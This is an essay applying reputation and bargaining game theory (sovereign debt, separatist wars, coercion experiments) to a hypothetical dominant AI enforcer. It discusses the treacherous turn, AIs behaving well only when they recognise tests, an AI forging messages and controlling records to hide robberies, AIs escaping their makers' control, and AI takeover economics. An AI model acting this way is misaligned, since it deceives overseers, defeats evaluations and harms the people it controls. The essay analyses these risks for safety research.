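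A country that has defaulted can regain access to credit by repaying part of its debt, as well as by waiting. In *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989), governments differ in how long they expect to stay in power, and those likely to fall soon care little about future credit. A default reveals that a government is of this kind. A more secure successor can show that it is different by repaying part of the old debt, which a short-lived government would not find worthwhile. Cole and colleagues found some partial repayment in almost all the historical cases where lending resumed. An enforcer that had robbed a community might similarly return some of the ships, but this would prove little if it had plenty to spare.

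An AI enforcer's type could change whenever someone retrained it or it modified itself. If its subjects could not see the change, they would be like the households in Phelan's model, and the more they trusted the enforcer, the more it would gain by betraying them.

### A lending game in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested whether people imitate honesty in this way. In each round of their game, one player decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan could repay it or keep the money. All the players knew that the game would last eight rounds. Most borrowers earned more by keeping the money, but there was a small, known probability that the experimenters had given a borrower payoffs that made repaying more profitable.

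The theory predicts that selfish borrowers will repay in the early rounds and default increasingly often towards the end. After playing the eight-round game many times, players behaved roughly this way, but borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders saw a 17 per cent chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, in addition to the chance the experimenters had created. They called this a "homemade" prior. If lenders required even odds of repayment, a 17 per cent belief alone would sustain lending until three rounds remained.

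Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour did not change in the direction the theory predicted, and homemade priors of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not explain the discrepancy. People seem to build reputations for honesty even when they know the interaction will end, but the model's exact calculations are a much less reliable guide to when they will stop.

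### Promises made before there is a record

A new enforcer has no past conduct to show, so it might try to prove its good character by promising a great deal. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, argues that this fails when the two sides deal only once. In Li's model, borrowers differ in how much property a court would seize from them if they defaulted, and investors cannot observe the amount.

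Suppose four in five borrowers are strong, meaning they would lose 0.75 units by defaulting, and the rest are weak and would lose only 0.1. Each unit invested is worth 2 to the borrower. If all of them offer 50 per cent interest, the investor allows for some defaults and invests 0.2. The strong borrowers repay 0.3 and are left with 0.1. The weak ones default, lose 0.1 and are left with 0.3.

A strong borrower could do better by offering slightly less than 20 per cent interest. An investor who was sure of repayment would still invest almost 0.2, and the borrower would keep about 0.16. A weak borrower would not make this offer, because it never pays the interest and would only get a slightly smaller investment. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower, so the original arrangement breaks down.

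Li shows that the same reasoning rules out every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same terms. The only offer left is one so modest that even the weakest borrower would honour it. In the example, every borrower offers 9.2 per cent interest, attracts an investment of 0.092 and earns 0.083. A strong borrower would earn 0.25 if investors could recognise it, but it cannot stand out by offering better terms, because a weak borrower would be at least as eager to offer them.

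The result assumes that borrowers differ only in what they would lose by breaking their word, that a default cancels the promised terms, and that investors interpret unexpected offers using the Intuitive Criterion. Under this rule, investors disregard any type of borrower that could not gain from the offer, whatever investors believed, if some other type could. Li notes that earlier studies of repeated relationships reach the opposite conclusion, and suggests that the difference comes from repetition or from the method used to select equilibria in those studies.

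An enforcer's founding promise resembles Li's single deal if subjects must commit their property before seeing how the enforcer behaves. They would then have to plan for the worst type of enforcer they could not rule out. In Li's example, a borrower with nothing to lose by defaulting attracts no investment. No court could take anything from a power without peers, so its subjects could hardly rule out, from its promise alone, that it too had nothing to lose by breaking its word.

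### An AI that behaves well while it is weak

An AI that became an enforcer would have a record from when people could still correct it or shut it down. Bostrom has warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad aims cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough that nobody can prevent it. While they were weak, an honest AI and a selfish one would behave alike, so good conduct would be little evidence of which one people were dealing with.

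Likewise, in the hundred-round example, the enforcer keeps its word in each of the first 90 rounds, yet its subjects remain exactly as doubtful about its character as they were at the start. They were right to trust it in those rounds only because it still needed them.

People can learn about an AI's character from its good conduct only if a selfish AI would sometimes have behaved worse. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to be honest or selfish, and that a selfish one would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests. After 100 clean tests, they should be 73 per cent sure that it is honest. But recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a selfish AI recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, but still misbehaved in 1 per cent of the rest, people should be only 52.5 per cent sure after 100 clean tests.

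Recognising a test does not make an AI dishonest, since an honest one might recognise it too and behave as it always does. If an AI cheats on a test, the result is still informative, perhaps more so if the AI knew that people were watching. A clean record is harder to interpret, because an AI that recognised the test may have behaved well only because it was being watched. The most useful test would offer an AI what looked like a real chance to take power unpunished, but more capable AIs are harder to fool.

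### What an inspection would change

Inspectors might avoid this difficulty if they could examine an AI's aims directly instead of inferring them from its conduct. If a reliable inspection found the AI honest, its subjects could trust it even in the last round. A selfish enforcer would no longer gain by imitating honesty, because the inspection would reveal its aims.

Removing doubt about the power's character could leave its subjects worse off. In the hundred-round example, a selfish enforcer lets everyone go safely for 90 rounds because they cannot be sure that it is selfish. If a public inspection revealed that it was, backward induction would apply again and trust would collapse in round 1. The households in Phelan's model also stop producing if everyone knows that the government is opportunistic and will remain so. In an endless game the discovery would do less harm, because a trigger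 strategy can restrain an enforcer known to be selfish.

An imperfect inspection might still help. Li finds that disclosing information improves a one-time deal only if it sometimes rules out the worst type. In that model, a report that an enforcer was probably honest would change nothing, but proof that it was not the worst type would let people deal with it as if it were the next worst.

The timing of an inspection matters even more. Before an AI becomes an enforcer, people who learn that it is selfish can refuse to give it power, so the knowledge is valuable even if it ends all trust. Afterwards, they can only hide their property and work less. Inspectors would also need the enforcer's permission by then, and it could control what they saw.

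## Would it rather be known for keeping its word or for punishing those who leave?

An enforcer that cares about its reputation may still rob people if it wants to be feared. Selten's chain store fights price wars to frighten off later competitors. An enforcer that expects many communities to leave has a similar motive to ruin the first one that goes, because the rest may then stay.

### Why governments fight early separatists

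The political scientist Barbara Walter found this motive in governments that face separatists. Bormann and Savun lay out the argument in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*. A first group demands self-rule, and the government concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the group gives up or rebels, and the government then has to decide again. A second group watches this before making its own demand. Conceding to the first group suggests that the government lacks resolve, so even a government that would rather settle has a reason to fight.

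The argument holds only if more challenges may follow, they resemble the first, and other groups can see what the government does. Those groups must also be unsure how determined the government is, just as newcomers are unsure about the chain store.

Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested this with data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. The data were complete for 86 movements in 51 countries. Walter scored each movement by the most it ever obtained, from 0 for nothing to 3 for independence, with limited reforms and territorial autonomy in between. Walter used the number of ethnic groups in a country as a proxy for the number of future challengers, since any group might one day want to leave.

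Governments with more ethnic groups conceded less. Walter's ordered probit model, which estimates how far each factor moves a case up or down a ranked scale of concessions, gave a coefficient of −0.10 for each additional group. If a movement would otherwise have a 59 per cent chance of getting nothing, ten more ethnic groups would raise that chance to 89 per cent. Governments also conceded less when the other groups made up more of the population or lived on strategically valuable land.

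Refusing seemed to work, because governments that turned down one challenger were less likely to face a second or third. In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), Walter argued that ethnic groups consider a government's past concessions when deciding whether to challenge it. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as a warning to the country's other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede.

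Laboratory evidence supports this. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter had people play a game like Selten's and varied the number of possible entrants. Players generally built tough reputations and profited from them, although some ignored the incentive.

### Do concessions really invite more demands?

The statistical result has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, compiled a list of 464 movements in 120 countries and found that Walter's data contained too many violent movements and too few from rich democracies. They also found that Walter had missed many concessions. For example, the data recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris, to whom India gave their own states, or for the Eritreans, who became independent.

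The two datasets share 51 movements. Walter recorded no concession to 59 per cent of them, while Sambanis and colleagues found at least a minor one in all but 4 per cent. When they used their own scores in Walter's model where they could, the coefficient shrank from −0.10 to −0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they kept Walter's scores but left out India.

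Some of their own scores are generous. They count Morocco's 1988 agreement to hold a referendum in Western Sahara as a concession of independence, although the vote never took place. Under a stricter rule that counted only concessions governments had largely carried out, the coefficient fell to −0.01. In a new sample of 101 movements, the strict rule produced the opposite result, with governments of more diverse countries conceding more.

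Sambanis and colleagues think governments sometimes worry about precedent, depending on how similar the cases are. If the United States let Puerto Rico become independent, Texas would learn little from it, because Puerto Rico is not a state. Defeating a weak group may likewise fail to impress a strong one.

Bormann and Savun examined the other half of the argument, whether concessions lead to further revolts. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013. When a government granted autonomy to a group after fighting it, other groups became more likely to start a war over territory, but only if they had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. The risk for these groups rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten years.

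They found no such effect when the government had conceded without a war, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of concession is weak. They cite India as an example. In the 1950s, Prime Minister Nehru conceded only to regional leaders who rejected violence, and no organised armed conflict followed in the Hindu heartland. When Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread in the north-east.

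These results favour an enforcer that lets communities leave peacefully, but they cover only wars. Peaceful concessions may still encourage other groups to make peaceful demands, as Bormann and Savun acknowledge. A government afraid of civil war could accept such demands, but an enforcer that lives off its subjects' work would lose income whether they left by force or peacefully.

### Why weak states resist strong ones

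The people under threat can care about reputation too. States usually make coercive demands of much weaker opponents, yet the demands often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes this to the weaker side's concern that a reputation for yielding would invite further demands. It may fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage them.

Suppose a strong state demands land worth 10 from a weak neighbour. The neighbour would lose 25 in total by fighting, but the demands would end. If it gives in, it expects two more demands of the same size, for a total loss of 30, so it fights.

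The strong state could avoid this war by asking for less than 5 at first, or by paying more than 5 in compensation. *Goliath's Curse* proposes both remedies. But the strong state has to know how much its neighbour fears later demands. If it wrongly thinks that the neighbour expects only one more, it will predict that the neighbour would lose 20 by giving in, and it will press ahead. Sechser argues that military strength contributes to such information problems.

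Sechser later found that states resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before or can project its power further. A critic on the blog Duck of Minerva objected that data on coercive threats seem to show that military weakness is an advantage, which contradicts a long tradition of research. Strong states may ask for more, in which case their threats would fail more often even if strength made any given demand more likely to succeed.

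### How power weakens a promise

A threat works only if the other side expects to be better off by obeying. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro therefore argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion requires a believable assurance as well as a believable threat. A state under threat must estimate how likely it is to suffer if it refuses and how likely it is to suffer even if it complies. Greater power raises both estimates, because a state that can win a war easily is more willing to start one now and more willing to threaten one again later.

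The same applies to an enforcer that charges for leaving. Suppose it demands a toll of 10 from a departing community and threatens damage worth 50 if the community refuses. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Enforcer | Risk of damage if the community refuses | Risk if it pays | Expected loss if it refuses | Expected loss if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately strong | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 | 15 |
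| Overwhelmingly strong | 95 per cent | 80 per cent | 47.5 | 50 |
| Overwhelmingly strong, with a record of restraint | 95 per cent | 30 per cent | 47.5 | 25 |

The community pays the first and third enforcers but not the second, even though the second's threat is as believable as the third's. Sechser would say that the community refuses to pay the second in order to look tough. Cebul and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the community expects to suffer even if it pays, and would rather keep what it can for now. Their explanation fits an enforcer's subjects better, because a community that cannot hurt the enforcer has little to gain from looking tough.

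They tested the theory in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatened to pressure American forces in the region. Some participants read that China was militarily superior there, and others that the United States was. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

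| Participants' views | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China having kept its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| China will carry out its threat if the United States refuses (five-point scale) | +0.40 | None |
| China will show restraint if the United States gives in (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| The United States should resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so, as the theory predicts. Keeping a single agreement more than made up for the assurance's lost credibility and did not make the threat look any weaker.

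On balance, power still helped China get its way. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical participant was unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so greater power had plenty of room to make the threat more believable. Nobody doubts that a power without peers can carry out a threat, so further strength could add little to the credibility of its threats but still make its promises harder to believe. The experiment provides only limited evidence for this, because its participants were citizens of a very powerful country imagining a rival of similar strength.

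Before Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he asked more than once for assurances that Washington would not try to remove him from power, and he got them. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably a breach of those assurances. A community that hands over its weapons or hidden savings in return for safe passage takes the same risk.

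### When each reputation pays

The running example, with its payoffs of 10 for trust, 60 for a robbery and 4 afterwards, leaves out subjects who would leave only if it were safe. Suppose the 10 units come from ten communities of equal size. If the enforcer lets the first leaver go, a share m of the communities will follow in the next period, and the enforcer will earn 10(1 − m) from then on. If it robs the first leaver, fear will keep all ten from leaving, and together they will yield 4.

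Keeping its word is worth at least as much to the enforcer as making an example of the first leaver if

δ[T(1 − m) − s] / (1 − δ) ≥ S − T,

where T, S and s are the three payoffs and δ is the discount factor. If nobody else would leave, m is zero and this is the basic condition again.

Subjects who stay may also decide that the enforcer is dangerous only to people who leave. They would then keep investing almost as before, and the fallback payoff s might be 8 instead of 4. The table shows the largest share of communities that can leave before the enforcer does better by robbing the first one to leave. It excludes whatever the enforcer could seize from the others, which would add to the temptation.

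| δ | Everyone who stays feels threatened (s = 4) | Only would-be leavers feel threatened (s = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 per cent | Robs even if nobody else would leave |
| 0.95 | 34 per cent | Robs even if nobody else would leave |
| 0.99 | 55 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Close to 1 | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |

A very patient enforcer would rather let half its subjects leave than rule the rest by fear, if they all see the robbery of a leaver as a sign that they could be robbed too. If they see leavers as a separate class of people, it will turn to fear even when only a fifth would leave.

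Most of the temptation to punish leavers comes from the property they carry, though. Suppose they carried nothing worth taking, and the enforcer lost 5 units by punishing one. With a δ of 0.95, it would punish the first leaver only if at least 63 per cent of the communities would otherwise follow, or 23 per cent if those who stayed did not feel threatened. Deterrence alone is therefore worth the loss of trust only when the enforcer is quite unpopular.

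An enforcer's reason to punish leavers depends on the share of communities that would leave, which cannot be inferred from the number of communities. A hundred contented communities give it less reason to punish than ten miserable ones. This may be one reason the number of ethnic groups predicts governments' behaviour so poorly.

The share of communities that leave also depends on whether they trust the promise. A community that trusts it can leave next year has less reason to leave this year, while one that expects the border to close may leave while it can. If the right to leave is believable, the enforcer could therefore lose fewer subjects than it fears.

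An enforcer can be both feared and trusted if it punishes one thing and permits another, for example by crushing armed revolts but letting every peaceful convoy through. Nehru's government did this when it conceded to peaceful movements and refused violent ones, and in the experiment China's restraint towards Vietnam did not weaken its threat. The two reputations conflict only when the enforcer wants to deter the act it has promised to allow.

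### An enforcer that needs no deterrent

A fearsome reputation is most useful to a power of limited strength. Governments make an example of early rebels because they cannot fight every group that might follow. An enforcer that can stop any ship with almost no effort can deal with each departure separately, so it gains little from frightening the others in advance.

The power may not need to stop the ships either. *Security and Separatism in the Contemporary World* argues that a state uses force against separatists when it foresees a war after the border changes. A power without peers has no such war to fear. If newcomers also replaced the communities that left, or if it lost nothing when they went, m would effectively be zero. Its only useful reputation would be for keeping its word, and it would let communities leave as long as the basic condition held.

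But income and security do not explain everything states do. Griffiths (2017) notes in *Who Counts?* that territory can matter as part of a nation's idea of itself, and that states often fight long and costly wars over land of little value. An enforcer that valued the unity of its realm for its own sake might hold on to communities it had no use for.

Without such an attachment, an enforcer that did not need its subjects' work or fear would have no reason to punish anyone as an example, and no reputation to lose by robbing its subjects. It would rob a rich community that left, but let a poor one go because its cargo was not worth seizing.

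## What would a dominant AI still lose by breaking its word?

We don't know whether a dominant AI would ever stop needing its subjects. Thompson (2025) takes a hopeful view in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applying economists' theories of bandits and autocrats to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The superintelligence in the paper gives no weight to people's welfare and wants what they own.

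### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

Thompson imagines an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step and asks each time whether the AI would take everything.

At first a government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The threat deters theft only if people would carry it out. Suppose the AI can either buy zinc or steal it, and people would lose 30 by ignoring a theft. If they would lose only 20 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 40 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals the zinc.

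Thompson next considers a case where AIs are too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival AI's territory. Each AI takes less than it could, because people would leave if it took everything. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Once the rivals disappear, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with secure control of a whole society has an "encompassing interest" in what that society produces. The AI may therefore do better to tax people and leave them enough to keep working. The basic condition applies to this choice, where T is the yearly tax, S is what the AI would get by taking everything once, and s is what it could still take in each later year. Thompson expects the AI to be patient enough to prefer the tax because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

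In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take from people and will never deal with them again. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and the AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. To get more, it has to pay them in advance. If the deal is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and it could earn 8 elsewhere today, it will pay as long as one unit of value on delivery is worth at least 0.8 to it now. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

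Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it is impatient.

### The monopolist protects producers, not promises

A patient monopolist spares people because they will keep producing, and it would do so whatever it had promised them. It taxes them and gives them nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves if that raised their output. This logic would not protect anyone too old or ill to work.

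People who leave are in a worse position than those who stay and work, because they will pay the AI nothing once they have gone. Suppose a community pays 1 unit of tax per period. If it leaves, an enforcer with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 loses future taxes worth 9 units, while a more patient one with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 99 units. A more patient enforcer is therefore gentler with people who stay but more reluctant to let anyone leave.

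Thompson does suggest that the AI might limit itself by announcing a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share, or a fair procedure before it takes anything. People would then produce more. Like a hegemon, the AI would have a motive to promise restraint but trouble being believed, because it would run the procedure itself.

Payment in advance protects only what people have yet to make, so it doesn't protect a departing community's existing ships and savings. The AI could also take back its payment after the zinc arrived, unless it had paid with something people use up at once, such as medical treatment. And people can withhold their work only if the AI cannot force them to do it.

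### What a robbery would cost later

Thompson's monopolist holds back because theft lowers its later income. People who have lost everything have less reason to produce, and the theft may also destroy tools or lives.

In the running example, the enforcer gives up 50 units now to avoid losing 6 in every later period, so honesty is like an investment that returns 12 per cent per period.

Now suppose machines take over some of the work that subjects stop doing when they no longer trust the enforcer:

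| Earnings per period after a robbery | Loss per period | Return on honesty | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 per cent | 0.893 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 per cent | 0.980 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 per cent | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none below 1 |

A machine that expected to last forever might accept a return of 2 per cent. But if it saw a 2 per cent chance in each period that it would stop needing its subjects, it would rob those who left, even if it otherwise valued future gains as much as present ones.

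The enforcer's wealth does not in itself weaken the restraint. Suppose its machines earn 990 units in every period, whatever its subjects do. It then earns 1,000 while they trust it, 1,050 when it robs a leaver and 994 in each period afterwards. It gains 50 from the robbery and loses 6 in each later period, as it would without the machines, so the lowest δ that restrains it is still 0.893. Machines weaken the restraint only if they can replace what the subjects would have produced.

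Better machines could also make robbery less tempting, because an AI that can build a ship for almost nothing gains little by seizing one. Land, metals and energy would be harder to copy, so a community that wanted to take those along could still be worth robbing long after its work had lost its value.

### Would it still need human work?

Thompson expects even a superintelligence to value human work because of comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time has a better use. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to repair its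 servers.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time the way the lawyer does. Salib and Goldstein think it might run short of computer chips or energy instead. Suppose a repair takes the AI one hour of chip time and 2 units of energy. A human worker would need no chips, but would use 20 units of energy for food, heating and travel.

| What is scarce | Value of an hour on a chip | Value of a unit of energy | Cost if the AI does the repair | Cost of keeping the worker |
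|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 1 | 102 | 20 |
| Energy | 5 | 10 | 25 | 200 |

The AI hires the worker when chips are scarce, but when energy is scarce, the worker uses more of it than the repair is worth. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

A more capable AI would probably still compete with people for energy and materials. Some expect it to be less likely to run short of energy, since it might build fusion reactors. But it could presumably build chips too, and would keep building them until another chip was worth little more than the energy and materials it took to make.

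Other writers expect machines to replace people more completely. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on them, and that this pressure will weaken as AI takes over people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the result to oil-rich countries, where rulers can neglect their people because the money comes from oil. On both accounts, the enforcer's fallback payoff in the running example would rise towards what it earns with its subjects' trust.

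Even if comparative advantage lasts, it implies only that the AI would gain something by trading with people, and the gain may be tiny. If the AI loses only 0.1 units a period when it forfeits their trust, it needs a discount factor δ of 0.998 to resist a prize of 50. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what the AI would pay them.

### When trade is worth more than an attack

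Salib and Goldstein use this possibility of trade to argue that advanced AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Under current law, a company may shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would therefore have a reason to strike first, and people who expected this would have a reason to strike before it did.

In one model, each side chooses in every round between attacking and trading. A surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A round of trade earns each side 3 and lets them trade again, so after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than it would have from a surprise attack.

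The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were necessary, but this is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor δ of 0.99 per round, even endless trade is worth only 300. Trade beats a surprise attack only if δ is above 0.9994. Hardly anyone is that patient from one year to the next, but if the two sides trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 per round corresponds to a yearly δ of 0.80. Frequent trade therefore makes peace much easier to sustain.

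For peace to hold, neither side can know in advance when trade will end, and war must be costly. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it can expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and it will accept peace only if people settle for about 2 per cent or less.

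Salib and Goldstein concede that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible." Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, likewise sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests that deals suit an AI that could try to seize power but might fail, whereas an AI without peers has already succeeded.

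Their plan also needs courts. A court can make an AI deliver a vaccine it had promised in return for computing time, but it could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. In episode 44 of an AI safety podcast, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib replied that reputation without law mostly supports small, close-knit communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly.

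An enforcer's subjects all deal repeatedly with the same power, so in that respect they resemble a village more than a market of strangers. But villagers need one another, while the enforcer may not need its subjects. The courts would also belong to the enforcer, so they could settle disputes among its subjects but not protect them from it.

### A bargain from before it was powerful

While people can still shut an AI down, they might offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to spend part of the universe's resources on a good future for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that the AI would take the deal and then ignore it.

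They see no practical reason for the AI to pay once it is a superintelligence, because people can then neither punish it nor offer it anything it could not take.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a dominant AI to keep its word out of honour either. A reputation for honesty benefits people only in the distant future, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than an ability to work out when honesty is useful, so people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same dislike. Even if it produced some preference for keeping deals, they doubt that the best way to satisfy it would involve free and happy people. They add that even human honour often fails when one side is much stronger, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans.

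This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is a prediction based largely on an analogy with evolution. Evidence from today's models can hardly refute it, since both writers accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans. But they regard the later superintelligence as a different individual, which the weaker AI's promises cannot bind. Few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Goldstein makes a similar point about bargains in general, that both sides can expect the terms to change when one side's power is growing fast.

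People would also need to know which AIs meant what they promised. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone deciding whether to buy a used car for 8,000 dollars. The car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should accept only if it is at least 80 per cent likely to work. A clever salesman shows good cars to mechanics and broken ones to customers who cannot tell the difference. An AI might similarly keep its deals only with people who could tell in advance whether it would keep them.

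Their institute has shown that such deals are possible between programs that can read each other's code. Its researchers designed a program called FairBot that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round, and even if their programmers used different languages. Neither needs a reputation, because each can check what the other will do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could do something similar but that humans understand AIs far too poorly to take part.

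Thompson agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than their conclusions suggest. Thompson's people produce new zinc every year, so the AI has a reason to treat them well every year. In the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, people hand over everything they have to offer at the start, so the AI has no such reason afterward. A promised right to leave is like Thompson's case as long as the enforcer needs the subjects who stay, but after that it is like the bargain.

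### When the enforcer keeps the records

An enforcer that controlled its subjects' communications could hide a robbery by blocking the victims' messages, or by writing home in their names to say they had arrived safely. Bostrom (2024) warns in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that AI may make it possible to impose one view of the world permanently, by automatically censoring dissent and using lie detectors to discourage forbidden thoughts.

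Suppose a robbery has some chance of becoming public, and that subjects still trust the enforcer if it stays secret. The table shows the lowest chance of exposure at which the enforcer in the running example would still keep its word.

| δ | It earns 4 a period once distrusted | It earns 9 a period once distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 93 per cent | Robs even if exposure is certain |
| 0.95 | 44 per cent | Robs even if exposure is certain |
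| 0.99 | 8 per cent | 51 per cent |

A very patient enforcer that depends on its subjects would not break its word even if the risk of exposure were only 10 per cent. But replacing their work and controlling their news reinforce each other, because an enforcer with less to lose from exposure can accept a higher risk of it.

The AI could also admit that it took the ships but deny that this broke the promise, claiming that the community owed taxes or that the crew carried a disease. Grossman and Van Huyck's excusable defaults depend on lenders being able to verify the excuse, but here the AI would hold the evidence and appoint the judges. Subjects would be safer with a promise that allowed no exceptions, because they could then treat any stopped convoy as a breach, though they would be worse off when a crew really did carry a disease.

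Leavers could promise to write home, and their friends could treat silence as proof that they had been robbed. This works only if the enforcer cannot forge the letters. A code word agreed in private might prevent forgery, unless the enforcer had listened to the conversation or could force the leavers to reveal the word.

Secrecy harms an enforcer that still needs trust. People who cannot check its record have less reason to trust it, and even an honest enforcer could not easily disprove a false rumour. Myerson's ruler could recruit more captains if he let them talk to one another. For the same reason, the enforcer might leave its subjects a means of communication that it could not read or alter. It could still shut this down later, but doing so would warn everyone. It would therefore probably wait until their reaction no longer mattered.

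### Its own copies and successors

A dominant AI that did not need people might still need other AIs. It could run as millions of copies or delegate work to systems with their own goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal to a contract with humanity partly because the contract would also protect AIs from each other. This argument requires several AIs with reason to fear one another, but a singleton by definition has no peer to fear.

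The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the AIs it would need to do so. Thompson mentions this argument but considers the harder case of an AI strong enough to control its agents.

Even agents that the enforcer could not fully control might not care how it treats humans. Copies with the same goals would approve of a robbery that served those goals. Agents with other goals would worry only if they thought they might be next. They might see no more resemblance between themselves and a departing human community than Myerson's courtiers see between themselves and aliens.

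Other AIs may not need the enforcer's record. If AIs can read each other's code, as FairBots do, they can check directly whether the enforcer will keep a promise to them. An enforcer that kept its word to those who could check, and cheated everyone else, would pass that inspection. A more capable successor that could inspect the old enforcer would likewise learn little more from how that enforcer had treated people.

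### Distant civilisations

Bostrom suggests that humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host", his term for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations in distant galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god. They may share norms, much as countries do, and a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what those norms require.

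Bostrom gives prudential reasons to respect such norms. A young civilisation may come into contact with an older one. Even if they never meet, the older civilisation could predict how the younger one behaves and act accordingly in places the younger one cares about. The older civilisation can then influence the younger one without reaching it, provided the younger one takes this into account.

This differs from ordinary reputation, in which subjects watch what the enforcer does and respond. A distant civilisation that cannot see the enforcer has to predict what an AI of that kind would do. An enforcer could not improve its standing by keeping promises for a thousand years and then stopping, because the prediction would also cover what it did afterwards.

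We also don't know what the host would want. Bostrom imagines that good cosmic citizens would be cooperative and modest, which might help people to whom an AI has made a promise. But the host may consist mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs usually end up with the same goal, Bostrom notes, they may prefer that our AI escape too. A community of superintelligences might also take promises to one another very seriously but give promises to humans no more weight than we give promises to livestock. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the idea's foundations, including the assumption that AIs and aliens would come to think alike.

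### Someone running a simulation

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes an audience of humans, who would at least care about humans. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, it could later simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, the people running the simulation would watch what it did. They would give it ten planets in the real universe if it spared humanity, but otherwise it could expect at best a single server to run on.

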